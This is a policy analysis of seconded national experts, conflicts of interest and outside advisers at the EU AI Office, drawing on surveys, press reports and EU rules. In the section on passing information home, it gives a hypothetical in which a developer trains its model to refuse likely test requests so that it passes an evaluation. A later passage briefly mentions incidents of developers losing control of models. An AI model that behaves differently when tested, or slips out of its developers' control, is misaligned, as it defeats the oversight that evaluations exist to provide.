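Trondal and colleagues conclude that loyalty to national governments is weak during a secondment, but this depends partly on how they classify the answers. They count loyalty to the home ministry as "departmental", meaning attachment to a policy field, and exclude it from national loyalty. In their table, 73 percent of current Dutch experts felt loyal to their ministry, which is the most important figure for anyone worried about pressure from an employer. Most of these experts also felt loyal to the Commission. Holding both loyalties becomes difficult when the ministry and the Commission want different things, but Trondal found in the Nordic survey that experts rarely felt such a conflict.

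The figures on contact with home also need to be compared with care. Among current Dutch experts, 51 percent were in touch at least weekly with Dutch ministries in their own field, against 6 percent of the Nordic group. But the Nordic experts were asked whether contact was "often" or "seldom", while the Dutch experts were asked for a frequency, such as once a week. The Nordic questionnaire also listed government agencies separately from ministries, and 21 percent of the Nordic experts had frequent contact with agencies.

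Former experts felt much more loyal to their national government than current ones did, and less loyal to the Commission. The researchers compared two groups and did not follow the same people over time, but the difference suggests that loyalty depends largely on where someone currently works. This is reassuring about experts while they are in Brussels, but less so about what they later do with confidential information they learned there.

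A larger survey followed in 2011. Trondal, Murdoch and Geys (2015), in *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence*, describe a questionnaire that went to all 1,098 seconded experts then at the Commission. About 400 replied:

400 ÷ 1,098 = 36 percent

Trondal and his co-authors asked how far each expert acted as a representative of the Commission and, separately, of the home government, then subtracted one score from the other. They did the same for the interests that experts emphasised in their proposals. On the whole, experts leaned towards the Commission. The researchers also tested the "revolving door" theory, that people who expect to go home avoid upsetting the employer they will return to, and found only weak support for it.

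How the Commission treated the experts seemed to matter more. Those who felt on an equal footing with permanent staff behaved more like them. This leaves the AI Office with an awkward choice, because the limits on what seconded experts may do protect its decisions but also remind the experts that they are outsiders.

Averages across nationalities can hide large differences between countries. Murdoch, Trondal and Geys (2016), in *Representative bureaucracy and seconded national government officials in the European Commission*, found that experts from countries that prefer national to EU powers more often saw themselves as representatives of their home government. Suvarierol, Busuioc and Groenleer (2013), in *Working for Europe?*, draw on interviews and surveys at the Commission and EU agencies to argue that career arrangements affect how far staff adopt the norm of "working for Europe". Their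 argument covers temporary staff in general, so it could also apply to the AI Office's contract agents.

All these surveys relied on self-reports. Taking instructions from home is against the rules, so any expert who did it would have had to admit breaking them. Trondal and his Dutch co-authors accept that experts may have presented themselves favourably, and that people who apply to work in Brussels may have been pro-European already. A stronger study would compare what experts wrote or recommended when their own country had something to lose.

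The respondents' jobs also differed from those in the AI Office. Of the 90 Dutch experts, only 9 worked in the competition department, whose investigations most resemble the AI Office's enforcement work. Another 3 were in the department that later became DG CONNECT. Most of the others worked on policy, and a ministry has a much stronger legitimate interest in the Commission's policy plans than in its confidential investigations.

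### What governments want from secondment

Ireland is open about its aims in seconding experts. In its 2021 strategy, *A Career for EU*, the Department of Foreign Affairs promised to fund 50 secondments a year, up from 24. The funding scheme places experts in "positions of strategic importance to Ireland" and helps each department keep in touch with the EU teams working on its subjects, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister Byrne remarks* from the launch. A few months earlier, a minister had told the Oireachtas (2021), the Irish parliament, that placing civil servants in key positions would "enhance our influence".

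Part of Ireland's motive for seconding experts was a shortage of permanent Irish staff in the EU institutions. The Irish Times' *Falling number of Irish working in EU institutions a serious problem* (2024) reported that about a third of Irish officials there were due to retire by 2026. The government feared losing influence over policy in its early stages, and secondment gets people into the Commission faster than waiting for new officials to pass a competition.

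By 2026, about 51 Irish civil servants were working as seconded experts (Government of Ireland, *Increased number of Irish officials working in EU Institutions*). Ireland had more seconded experts at the Commission per head than any other member state (Government of Ireland, *Ireland on track to be appropriately represented in EU within 12 months*). The government invites its experts to Dublin once a year to share what they have learned with the rest of the civil service (Government of Ireland, *Minister Byrne renews call for increased Irish representation in EU institutions*).

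An expert can serve all these aims without breaking Article 7. The aims apply to the EU institutions generally and don't show that Ireland has a plan for the AI Office. Still, Google, Meta and OpenAI have their European headquarters in Ireland, so a post in the unit that supervises their models would be strategically important to the country.

The evidence for other countries is older and often second-hand. Trondal and his Dutch co-authors cite a 2001 report by Statskontoret, a Swedish government agency, which indicated that Britain used its experts to influence the Commission. The British Cabinet Office coordinated the policy centrally, while Sweden had no overall strategy. Several Dutch and Scandinavian experts believed that France made the most of its experts, and one said that the French government consulted its experts directly. These are outsiders' impressions of a competing country,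 and only one of the 71 people in Trondal's 2004 survey was French.

The Dutch themselves had mixed success. One expert from the agriculture ministry worked on plant and animal health barriers to trade, and thought it very important for an exporting country to have someone in that position. Yet about half of the former experts told Suvarierol and van den Berg that their employer took too little interest in what it could gain from the secondment. Another expert's boss visited the expert's department without stopping by to see them.

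Many Dutch experts found that secondment did little for their careers. Only 27 of 43 former experts (63 percent) were working for their old employer when surveyed. A ministry can't easily demand favours from its experts if it loses touch with them during secondment and has no good job for them afterwards.

### A Hungarian intelligence officer on secondment

Panyi (2025), in *Inside the Fall of Viktor Orbán's Secret Brussels Spy Network*, describes a much more serious abuse. More than a dozen insiders, mostly unnamed, told the Hungarian investigative outlet Direkt36 and its Belgian and German partners that Hungary's foreign intelligence service had stationed officers at the country's Permanent Representation in Brussels to gather information from Hungarians in the EU institutions.

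One officer, whom Panyi calls E., dealt with security matters there in 2013 and 2014. The intelligence service then placed E. as a "national expert" in a counterintelligence unit of one of the EU's security departments. In its summary of the investigation, Euronews wrote that the agent was seconded to the Commission and had access to sensitive data.

Two Hungarian Commission officials recognised E.'s name and wrote to the Commission's security department. According to one of them, a member of the department's staff replied that the matter was not serious because E. had not worked on anything relevant to Hungary's interests and the secondment would end in a few days.

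The Commission opened an inquiry after the press reports and confirmed in an internal report that a Hungarian network had operated in Brussels between 2013 and 2016 (bne IntelliNews, *EU investigation confirms spy network at Hungarian diplomatic mission in Brussels*, 2026, citing Politico). It found no evidence that the network had recruited any Commission staff (Zsiros, *EU clears Hungary's Várhelyi in Brussels spying probe*, 2026) and said that "no serious security breach could be identified" (Agence Europe, *Allegations of internal spying by Hungary*, 2026). The Commission admitted that its powers to investigate were limited. Neither Zsiros nor bne IntelliNews mentions E.'s secondment, so that part of the story still depends on Panyi's sources.

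If the account is true, the Commission let a government choose an intelligence officer for a job in counterintelligence. A ban on taking instructions from a home government would not stop someone whose real job is to follow them. However, the network mainly targeted Hungarians who already worked for the EU. A Commission source told Panyi that officers pressed Hungarian staff to rewrite or remove passages of reports. A government willing to do this can also pressure the Commission's own employees, so replacing seconded experts with contract agents would not remove the risk.

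### Choosing the candidates

France is a hard case for the AI Office because it is home to Mistral, one of Europe's leading developers of GPAI models. Kroet reported in 2024 that France was also among the countries sceptical about the technical details of the AI Act. A French ministry might want the AI Office to treat Mistral gently or its American competitors strictly. None of the evidence above shows France using a seconded expert to seek either, but how well such an attempt would work still matters.

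The French ministry could forward only candidates who share its views, which would keep a French critic of Mistral out of the competition for a seconded post. But the AI Office would still have to choose the ministry's preferred candidate over candidates from up to 26 other countries, and France could not decide which cases the expert worked on.

Governments may also have less control over who applies than the formal procedure suggests. Trondal cites the Swedish report's finding that most secondments began with a Commission department or with the experts themselves. Sometimes a national agency lent an expert without its ministry knowing.

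The small number of posts limits this channel further. If the AI Office's two enforcement units have about six seconded experts, as estimated earlier, at least 21 of the 27 member states have nobody on secondment there.

The Decision's conflict-of-interest rules don't specifically bar experts from cases about companies from their own country, but a sensible head of unit would keep a French expert in the AI Safety unit away from cases about Mistral. Cases against Mistral's competitors are more difficult, because France has an interest in those too and it is much easier to overlook. Excluding French experts from all of these cases would leave them very little enforcement work.

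### Passing information home

The surveys offer the most support for this channel. Suvarierol and van den Berg found that 53 percent of current Dutch experts sent written information to their home organisation at least once a month. Some described themselves as an "antenna" or "ambassador" for their employer, or even an "infiltrator". One said that advance notice of the Commission's plans allowed colleagues at home to prepare amendments, alliances or "sabotage strategies".

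Much of this contact may be harmless. The Commission wants national administrations to learn from secondments, and the 53 percent figure could cover public documents as well as confidential drafts. One former expert regularly sent colleagues in The Hague a newsletter about the work in Brussels.

A short message could seriously damage an investigation. If the French expert learned that the Office planned to test Mistral's model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, a warning through the ministry would give the company time to prepare, for example by training the model to refuse the kind of request the testers were likely to make. The warning would be most useful before the Commission asked for access, because after that Mistral would know about the test anyway. A leak about an American competitor could include trade secrets.

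The limits on a seconded expert's tasks do little to stop the expert from passing information to their home government. An official has to approve the expert's reports and sign any resulting decision, but the expert can phone their government without anyone's approval. The AI Office can reduce this risk by giving people access only to the files they need and recording who opens them. These controls should apply to all staff, not only seconded experts.

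Commission officials can be responsible for leaks too. One former Dutch expert told Trondal and colleagues that a head of unit at the Commission had used the expert to leak information to the Dutch side. In another case, a ministry told its civil servants to avoid their seconded colleague in Brussels so that the colleague could not pass them classified information.

Security clearance would not solve the problem. A Commission source told Panyi that when EU staff need access to classified documents, their home country's intelligence service receives their papers for vetting. Clearance may keep out people with obvious security problems, but each government also learns from the vetting which of its citizens are working on the most sensitive files.

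### Influence on drafts

An expert can favour a national point of view without meaning to. Dutch experts told Suvarierol and van den Berg that their ministry did not need to instruct them, because they already influenced proposals by "thinking as a Dutchman". The two researchers considered this influence important because later readers may change parts of a first draft but rarely its general spirit.

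A French expert might sincerely believe that Europe's smaller AI companies cannot afford extensive testing, and could therefore draft easier questions for Mistral than for OpenAI and regard this as fair. Article 7 requires impartiality but gives a head of unit no way to recognise such a bias. Asking someone of another nationality to review the draft would help more, as would putting the same basic questions to every company.

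The risk in enforcement may be lower than the Dutch experience suggests. Someone drafting a new policy can choose between many reasonable options, but a request for information or a preliminary finding has to fit the AI Act. Still, as with testing, a draft that is too lenient is less likely to draw an objection than one that is too harsh.

Commission officials sometimes ask seconded experts how their governments would react to a policy proposal, which can save months of argument over something that several countries would reject. Asking such questions during an investigation would be risky. For example, asking a French expert how the French government would react to a fine on Mistral would invite the political pressure that Article 7 is supposed to keep out.

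### The AI Board and direct political pressure

France doesn't need a seconded expert to make its views known. Like every member state, it has a seat on the AI Board, which the Office must consult before it evaluates a general-purpose AI model. France should therefore hear about a planned evaluation of a Mistral model through an official channel. It could then argue against the evaluation, but it would have to do so in front of 26 other governments that have much less reason to protect a French company, and the Office doesn't have to follow the Board's advice.

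A seconded expert could tell France things that the Board may never learn, such as which answers the investigators doubted or how they designed a test. The expert could also influence small technical judgements that no government would think to raise at a Board meeting.

To influence a decision as important as a fine, French ministers would probably go above a seconded expert, to the commissioner in charge or the Commission's president. Each government also nominates one of the 27 commissioners, although commissioners, like seconded experts, must not take instructions from governments. Public criticism can also work, as it did when President Macron and others objected to Fiona Scott Morton's appointment.

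## Can universities and industry-linked bodies place people in the AI Office?

Universities and non-profit research institutes can lend staff to the AI Office, but the Commission's head of personnel must approve each case. AI companies cannot lend staff unless the commissioner responsible for personnel makes an exception. Academia and industry probably don't rely much on secondment, because both have easier ways to reach the Office.

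### Which employers may lend an expert

Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008* (2008), experts normally come from a public administration or an intergovernmental organisation. "Public administration" includes ministries, courts, central banks, local authorities and the staff of national parliaments, and none of these employers has to pass a further test.

Any other employer needs individual permission. The head of personnel may give it if the Commission needs specific expertise for a time and the employer fits one of two descriptions:

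- It is an independent university or research organisation that does not aim to make profits for redistribution.
- It is in fact part of the public sector. A law or regulation must have created it, it must be attached to a public administration, and most of its money must come from public funds. Less than half of its activity may be in competition with others on the market.

The limits on funding and market activity apply only to the second group. A non-profit research organisation could therefore earn most of its income from companies and still qualify. The word "independent" might rule out an extreme case, but the Decision doesn't define it. The head of personnel also relies on the country's Permanent Representation for the facts about the employer, so the Commission has to judge the employer using information from the government that wants to lend the expert.

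The commissioner responsible for personnel can also "exceptionally" accept an employer that fails one or more of these criteria. The scope of this waiver is debatable. Recital 3, which explains the purpose of the rules, contains no such exception and limits other employers to public bodies and independent non-profit ones, so that private interests do not compromise the Commission's independence. But the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, noted in a decision of March 2010 that the waiver still allows the Commission to take experts from the private sector. A cautious commissioner could reserve the waiver for borderline cases, such as a public agency that earns slightly more than half its income commercially.

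The commissioner must report regularly on the use of the waiver, but only to the Commission. None of these reports appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how often, if ever, commissioners use it. The European Commission's *SNE Privacy Statement* describes seconded experts as employees of national administrations or intergovernmental organisations. This suggests that other employers are uncommon, although a privacy notice would not usually list exceptions.

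### When private firms lent experts

The Commission used to accept experts from companies openly. A European Ombudsman press release from the mid-2000s included private-sector employees in its definition of a seconded expert and put the total number of seconded experts at around 900. The Commission's 2006 rules stated that experts "should also be available from the private or voluntary sector", with the head of personnel approving each one.

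This became a scandal in early 2008, when the German journalists Sascha Adamek and Kim Otto published *Der gekaufte Staat* ("The Bought State"), a book about company employees working inside German ministries and the Commission. Campaigners took up the Commission cases. According to Hoedeman's *Conflicts of Interests in the EU* (2008), private firms were paying 33 seconded experts, one of whom, an employee of a German coal producer, had helped write a Commission strategy paper on the future use of coal. *European Commission fails to act against conflicts of interest* (2008), a press release from ALTER-EU, a coalition of more than 160 groups, also cited an employee of the accounting firm KPMG who was working on corporate taxation.

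If there were still about 900 seconded experts, the 33 made up a small share:

33 ÷ 900 = 3.7 percent

Hoedeman called all 33 of them lobbyists, which may be unfair to some, since a company's engineer can know a subject well without ever having lobbied anyone. The coal case is hard to defend whatever the person's job title, because the employer paying the salary stood to gain or lose from the paper.

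On 6 March 2008 ALTER-EU demanded that the Commission announce an end to the practice and disclose all recent cases. According to the Commission, Siim Kallas, the vice-president in charge of staff, had already frozen new secondments from bodies outside the public sector in January, after questions from the European Parliament. But the Commission did not formally tell its departments of the freeze until June.

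According to the Ombudsman's decision, the Commission's trade department told a Greek lawyer in private practice around the end of January that it had accepted him, subject to approval by the head of personnel. He resigned from his job in March, although the trade department had warned him to wait, and the head of personnel turned him down on 21 March. The Commission apologised for the poor communication but refused to pay him the €1,000 or more that the Ombudsman proposed. It pointed out that his resignation would have disqualified him anyway, since a seconded expert must remain employed by their home employer. The Ombudsman found no unlawful discrimination against private-sector candidates. It did find maladministration, because the Commission had failed to inform all the departments concerned.

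In a parliamentary question, *Assurde modifiche nell'attuazione della decisione della Commissione europea C(2006)2033*, Bobošíková (2008) complained that the freeze penalised Czech experts and others whose governments had moved public tasks to organisations under private law. Experts doing the same public-interest work could therefore come to Brussels from one country but not from another. She asked whether the Commission would make exceptions for private organisations that a member state declared to serve the general interest.

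The Commission's November 2008 Decision gave her only part of what she wanted. It admits public bodies outside the ordinary administration, but a body founded under private law may not meet the requirement that it was created by legislation, and would then need the commissioner's waiver. The Commission may have written the waiver for such bodies rather than for companies.

### How four employers would fare

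| Employer | Can it lend an expert to the AI Office? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| University AI laboratory with company grants | Yes, with permission from the head of personnel | Whether the university counts as independent |
| Applied research institute with industrial contracts | Probably, if it is non-profit | Whether so much contract work affects its independence |
| Standards body | Only if it is public, or with a waiver | Who created it and who funds it |
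| AI company | Only with a waiver | How far the commissioner is willing to stretch the exception |

For the **university laboratory**, the employer is normally the university as a whole. Suppose an AI company pays €2 million of a laboratory's €4 million yearly budget, and the university's total budget is €800 million. The company funds half of the laboratory but only 0.25 percent of the university:

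€2 million ÷ €800 million = 0.25 percent

The seconded researcher, whose colleagues' jobs depend on the grant, would be well aware of it, but an official checking whether the university is independent would have no reason to notice it.

The **applied research institute** has a more visible link to industry. Suppose it earns €60 million of its €100 million budget by competing for company contracts and gets the rest from the government. It would fail the public-sector test on both funding and market activity. But if it is non-profit, it could still qualify as a research organisation, a category to which neither limit applies. A public agency with the same accounts would need a waiver. The Decision is therefore stricter about commercial income for a body close to the state than for one further away, which is odd for a rule meant to keep out private interests.

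A **standards body** would usually have to qualify as part of the public sector, since its main work is not research. A state standards office might qualify, but a private association funded by membership fees and the sale of standards would not. Companies have less need for secondment here, because they can send their own specialists to the committees that draft the standards. The current European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission for more transparency in how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

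The **AI company** fails every test. It could set up a non-profit research institute and try to lend staff from there, but an attentive head of personnel would question the independence of an institute with one corporate funder. It would be easier for an employee to move to a university or a ministry and wait the required 12 months. The tests cover only the present employer, so they would not reveal a promise by the company to take the person back later.

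Even an expert from a ministry can have ties to a company. ALTER-EU described a lobbyist for the chemicals firm BASF who moved to the German economics ministry while BASF kept paying the salary. The 2008 Decision would exclude that arrangement because the ministry must employ the expert and pay the salary itself, but it would not exclude someone the ministry had properly hired from BASF a year earlier.

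### Conflict-of-interest safeguards

Once the employer has passed the tests, the expert and the employer must both confirm in writing that they know of no reason why the expert should not do the planned work. Both must also report any change that could later create a conflict. The department keeps the letters, and the personnel department can ask to see them.

The European Commission also bars experts from keeping or acquiring a financial interest in a company under its authority, including any GPAI provider the Office supervises, if the interest could impair their independence. The Decision sets no threshold, so someone has to judge whether €5,000 of shares, for example, is too much for an expert who tests that company's models. Experts must also declare any paid professional activity of their spouse.

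Seconded experts need advance permission for outside activities, paid or unpaid, and the department consults their home employer before giving it. A university researcher would need permission to advise a start-up, for example. To publish a text on the EU's work, the researcher must first tell the head of unit, who has 30 working days to object by showing that the text would seriously harm the EU's interests. If the head of unit doesn't respond in that time, the researcher may publish. Anything the researcher creates as part of the job, such as a new test for dangerous capabilities, belongs to the EU rather than the university.

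These rules deal reasonably well with an expert who owns shares or has a second job, but badly with funding the employer receives. The ban on financial interests covers only what the expert holds. The written confirmation could in principle also cover a research grant, because the employer must make sure there is no conflict. But the university decides for itself whether the grant is a conflict it should report. If it believes that funders never sway its researchers, it can sign the confirmation in good faith without mentioning the grant.

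Such a grant could bias a researcher for or against the company under investigation. A researcher whose laboratory depends on one AI company might be too lenient with that company or too hard on its competitor. If several competing companies fund the laboratory, their interests might partly cancel out, though all of them would probably prefer less demanding tests.

The Ombudsman criticised the same weakness in 2017, after an inquiry into the special advisers who assist individual commissioners. Emily O'Reilly, then Ombudsman, concluded that the Commission should not rely on an adviser's own judgement about conflicts but should "establish its own view". Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), the campaign group that had raised the point, reported that she also credited the Commission with some improvements. The AI Office could follow this advice for seconded experts without changing the 2008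 Decision, which already makes the department jointly responsible for avoiding conflicts. It could ask each university for a list of the AI companies that have funded the expert's research group in the past five years.

After the secondment, the expert keeps a general duty of integrity and discretion but does not need approval for the next job. The Commission does assess some of the jobs its own former employees take, though critics have often found those checks too weak or too secret. When the senior antitrust official Henrik Morch left for the law firm Paul, Weiss in 2024, the Commission refused to immediately publish the restrictions it had placed on him, according to Schickler (2024), in *EU Commission rejects greater transparency after ‘corrosive’ revolving door scandal*. The European Ombudsman does not always side with the critics. Its inquiry into a former staff member's move to a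 transnational corporation ended with no finding of maladministration (*How the European Commission responded to concerns about a former staff member's*, 2025).

A seconded researcher could go straight from testing a company's model to working at a laboratory that the company funds, and the Decision would not even require a letter to the Commission. The Ombudsman does not appear to have examined a conflict of interest involving a seconded expert in the AI Office.

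### Hiring people from companies and universities

The best-known specialists to join the Office from industry and academia seem to have been ordinary recruits. Transformer names three as successes in attracting talent and does not describe any of them as on secondment. Jan Brauner, the first member of the AI Safety unit, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz had worked at the UK's AI Security Institute.

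Google would have needed a waiver to lend Möller to the Office, but the Office was free to hire him. A recruit no longer depends on the old employer for a salary, though he or she may still have ties to it through shares, friendships or the hope of returning.

ALTER-EU objected to this route too. In *Commission's refusal to address Revolving Door problem triggers Ombudsman complaint*, it accused the Commission of letting industry recruit its former employees, taking lobbyists onto its own staff, and failing to enforce existing rules. The European Ombudsman has said that people who leave may misuse confidential information or lobby their old colleagues, but that recruiting staff with private-sector experience can benefit the EU civil service. The AI Office is a clear example of that benefit, because companies build most of the leading models, and someone who has worked at such a company is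 more likely to notice when a company's answer leaves something out.

Officials also travel in the other direction. Hoedeman reported that 381 Commission officials went on sabbatical in 2007 and that 40 percent of them went to the private sector:

381 × 0.40 = 152

That is more than four times the 33 experts whom companies were lending to the Commission around the same time. So even when companies could lend experts freely, secondment may not have been the Commission's largest personal link with them. The Commission kept the officials' names and functions confidential, citing personal data protection.

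### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel is open to many more academics than secondment is. Its 60 members advise the Office on which models pose systemic risks and how to evaluate them, and can send it formal alerts. Most work at universities, according to the European Commission, and the others work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. They keep their normal jobs and serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

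The independence rules for panel members are more specific than those for seconded experts. During their term, members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one (Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*). They may not take instructions from anyone, and the AI Office must have procedures for managing conflicts of interest (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). In its call for candidates, the European Commission (2025) required a declaration of any interest that others might reasonably see as compromising, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and promised to publish the declarations of those it selected.

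A journalist can therefore look up the declared interests of a professor who advises the Office a few days a year, but not those of a seconded expert who works there full time and may see a company's source code. There is no obvious reason for this difference. The Commission could publish a short declaration of interests for every seconded expert on enforcement work, or at least for those from outside government.

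The panel's rules also have gaps. They bar members from having a current contract with an AI provider, but many companies fund research through a contract with the university. It is unclear whether that puts the professor in a "contractual relationship" with the company. The public declaration should at least reveal such funding. The rules do not exclude people who have worked for AI companies or plan to in the future.

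The Commission tried to spread the seats widely. It required that at least 80 percent of members come from EU countries or the four EFTA countries, as EU Reporter's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* notes, and allowed no more than three nationals of any country. By the nationalities on its published list, 50 of the 60 members meet the first condition:

50 ÷ 60 = 83 percent

Every member state has at least one national on the panel. Secondment can cover far fewer member states, since the two enforcement units probably have only about six seconded experts between them. But panel members serve in a personal capacity, so their governments gain no formal say.

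Influence within academia is less evenly spread. Ten members belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers (ELLIS, 2026). Five, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former members of a single research centre at the University of Cambridge. This could be because few people work on the risks of advanced models, but it could also mean that members share assumptions about which risks matter. A declaration of financial interests would not show those assumptions.

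The Commission named Alessandro Abate the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser in July, but its list of panel members, on a page last updated on 5 November 2026, still includes him. If he holds both roles, he sits on an independent panel that advises the Office he works for. He may equally have left the panel without the Commission correcting the list.

The panel has quickly become involved in enforcement questions. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models and about self-improving AI systems. It first met in person on 23 November (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

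Industry is formally represented on another body, the Advisory Forum, which has 174 members according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). A company can openly argue for its position there, but membership does not give it access to the Office's case files.

### Evaluators, contractors and special advisers

The Office can also bring in outside specialists to evaluate a model, once the Commission has checked their links with AI companies. The Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators need to be, and published a report on it (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

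Independent evaluators are hard to find in such a small field. The organisations with the most experience of testing advanced models have often gained it by working with the companies that make them. Excluding everyone with such a link may leave the Office with hardly anyone able to do the tests, but evaluators who have one may hesitate to embarrass a company that could be a future client.

The Commission has already had trouble with a contractor's interests in another field, when it hired BlackRock Investment Management, a huge investor, to study environmental and social rules in banking. The Ombudsman ruled that the Commission had not adequately considered the conflict of interest, according to Keating's *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*. Afterwards, the EU changed its procurement law to exclude bidders with professional conflicts of interest,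 and the Commission told its staff to apply the exclusion (European Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration*). The new rule should cover any company that bids to test models for the AI Office.

Special advisers have the closest access to political leaders. They work part-time for individual commissioners, and many continue to work for companies, law firms or universities, as the European Ombudsman explained in its inquiry. The Commission must verify that they have no conflict of interest. Rolf Linkohr, a former member of the European Parliament, advised the energy commissioner while running a consultancy for large energy firms. According to Hoedeman, the Commission dismissed him when he did not declare in time that he had no conflict.

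| Way in | May the person keep an outside employer? | Main check on industry ties |
|---|---|---|
| Secondment | Yes, the home employer must keep paying the salary | Employer tests and unpublished written confirmations |
| Direct hiring | Normally no | The Commission's conflict-of-interest rules for staff |
| Scientific Panel | Yes, but not an AI provider | Published declarations of interest |
| Outside evaluation | Yes | The Commission checks links, and the company can object |
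| Contract for services | Yes | The Commission excludes bidders with professional conflicts |
| Special adviser | Yes, including a company | The Commission must verify that there is no conflict |

In June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, to advise its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Henna Virkkunen on the use of AI in industry. *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reported that Siemens had helped get the EU's AI rules weakened just weeks before the appointment. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the AI rules in the European Parliament, objected that Siemens would now "get to decide how we are going to integrate AI".

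Four civil society organisations complained to the Ombudsman about a possible conflict of interest (European Ombudsman, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations*, 2026), and the Ombudsman had opened an inquiry by September, according to Gonçalves's *Da administração da Siemens para Bruxelas* (2026). Snabe's task is to promote industrial AI, and he has no known part in enforcing the GPAI rules. But he advises the commissioner politically responsible for the AI Office while chairing a company that would need a waiver to lend the Office an engineer.
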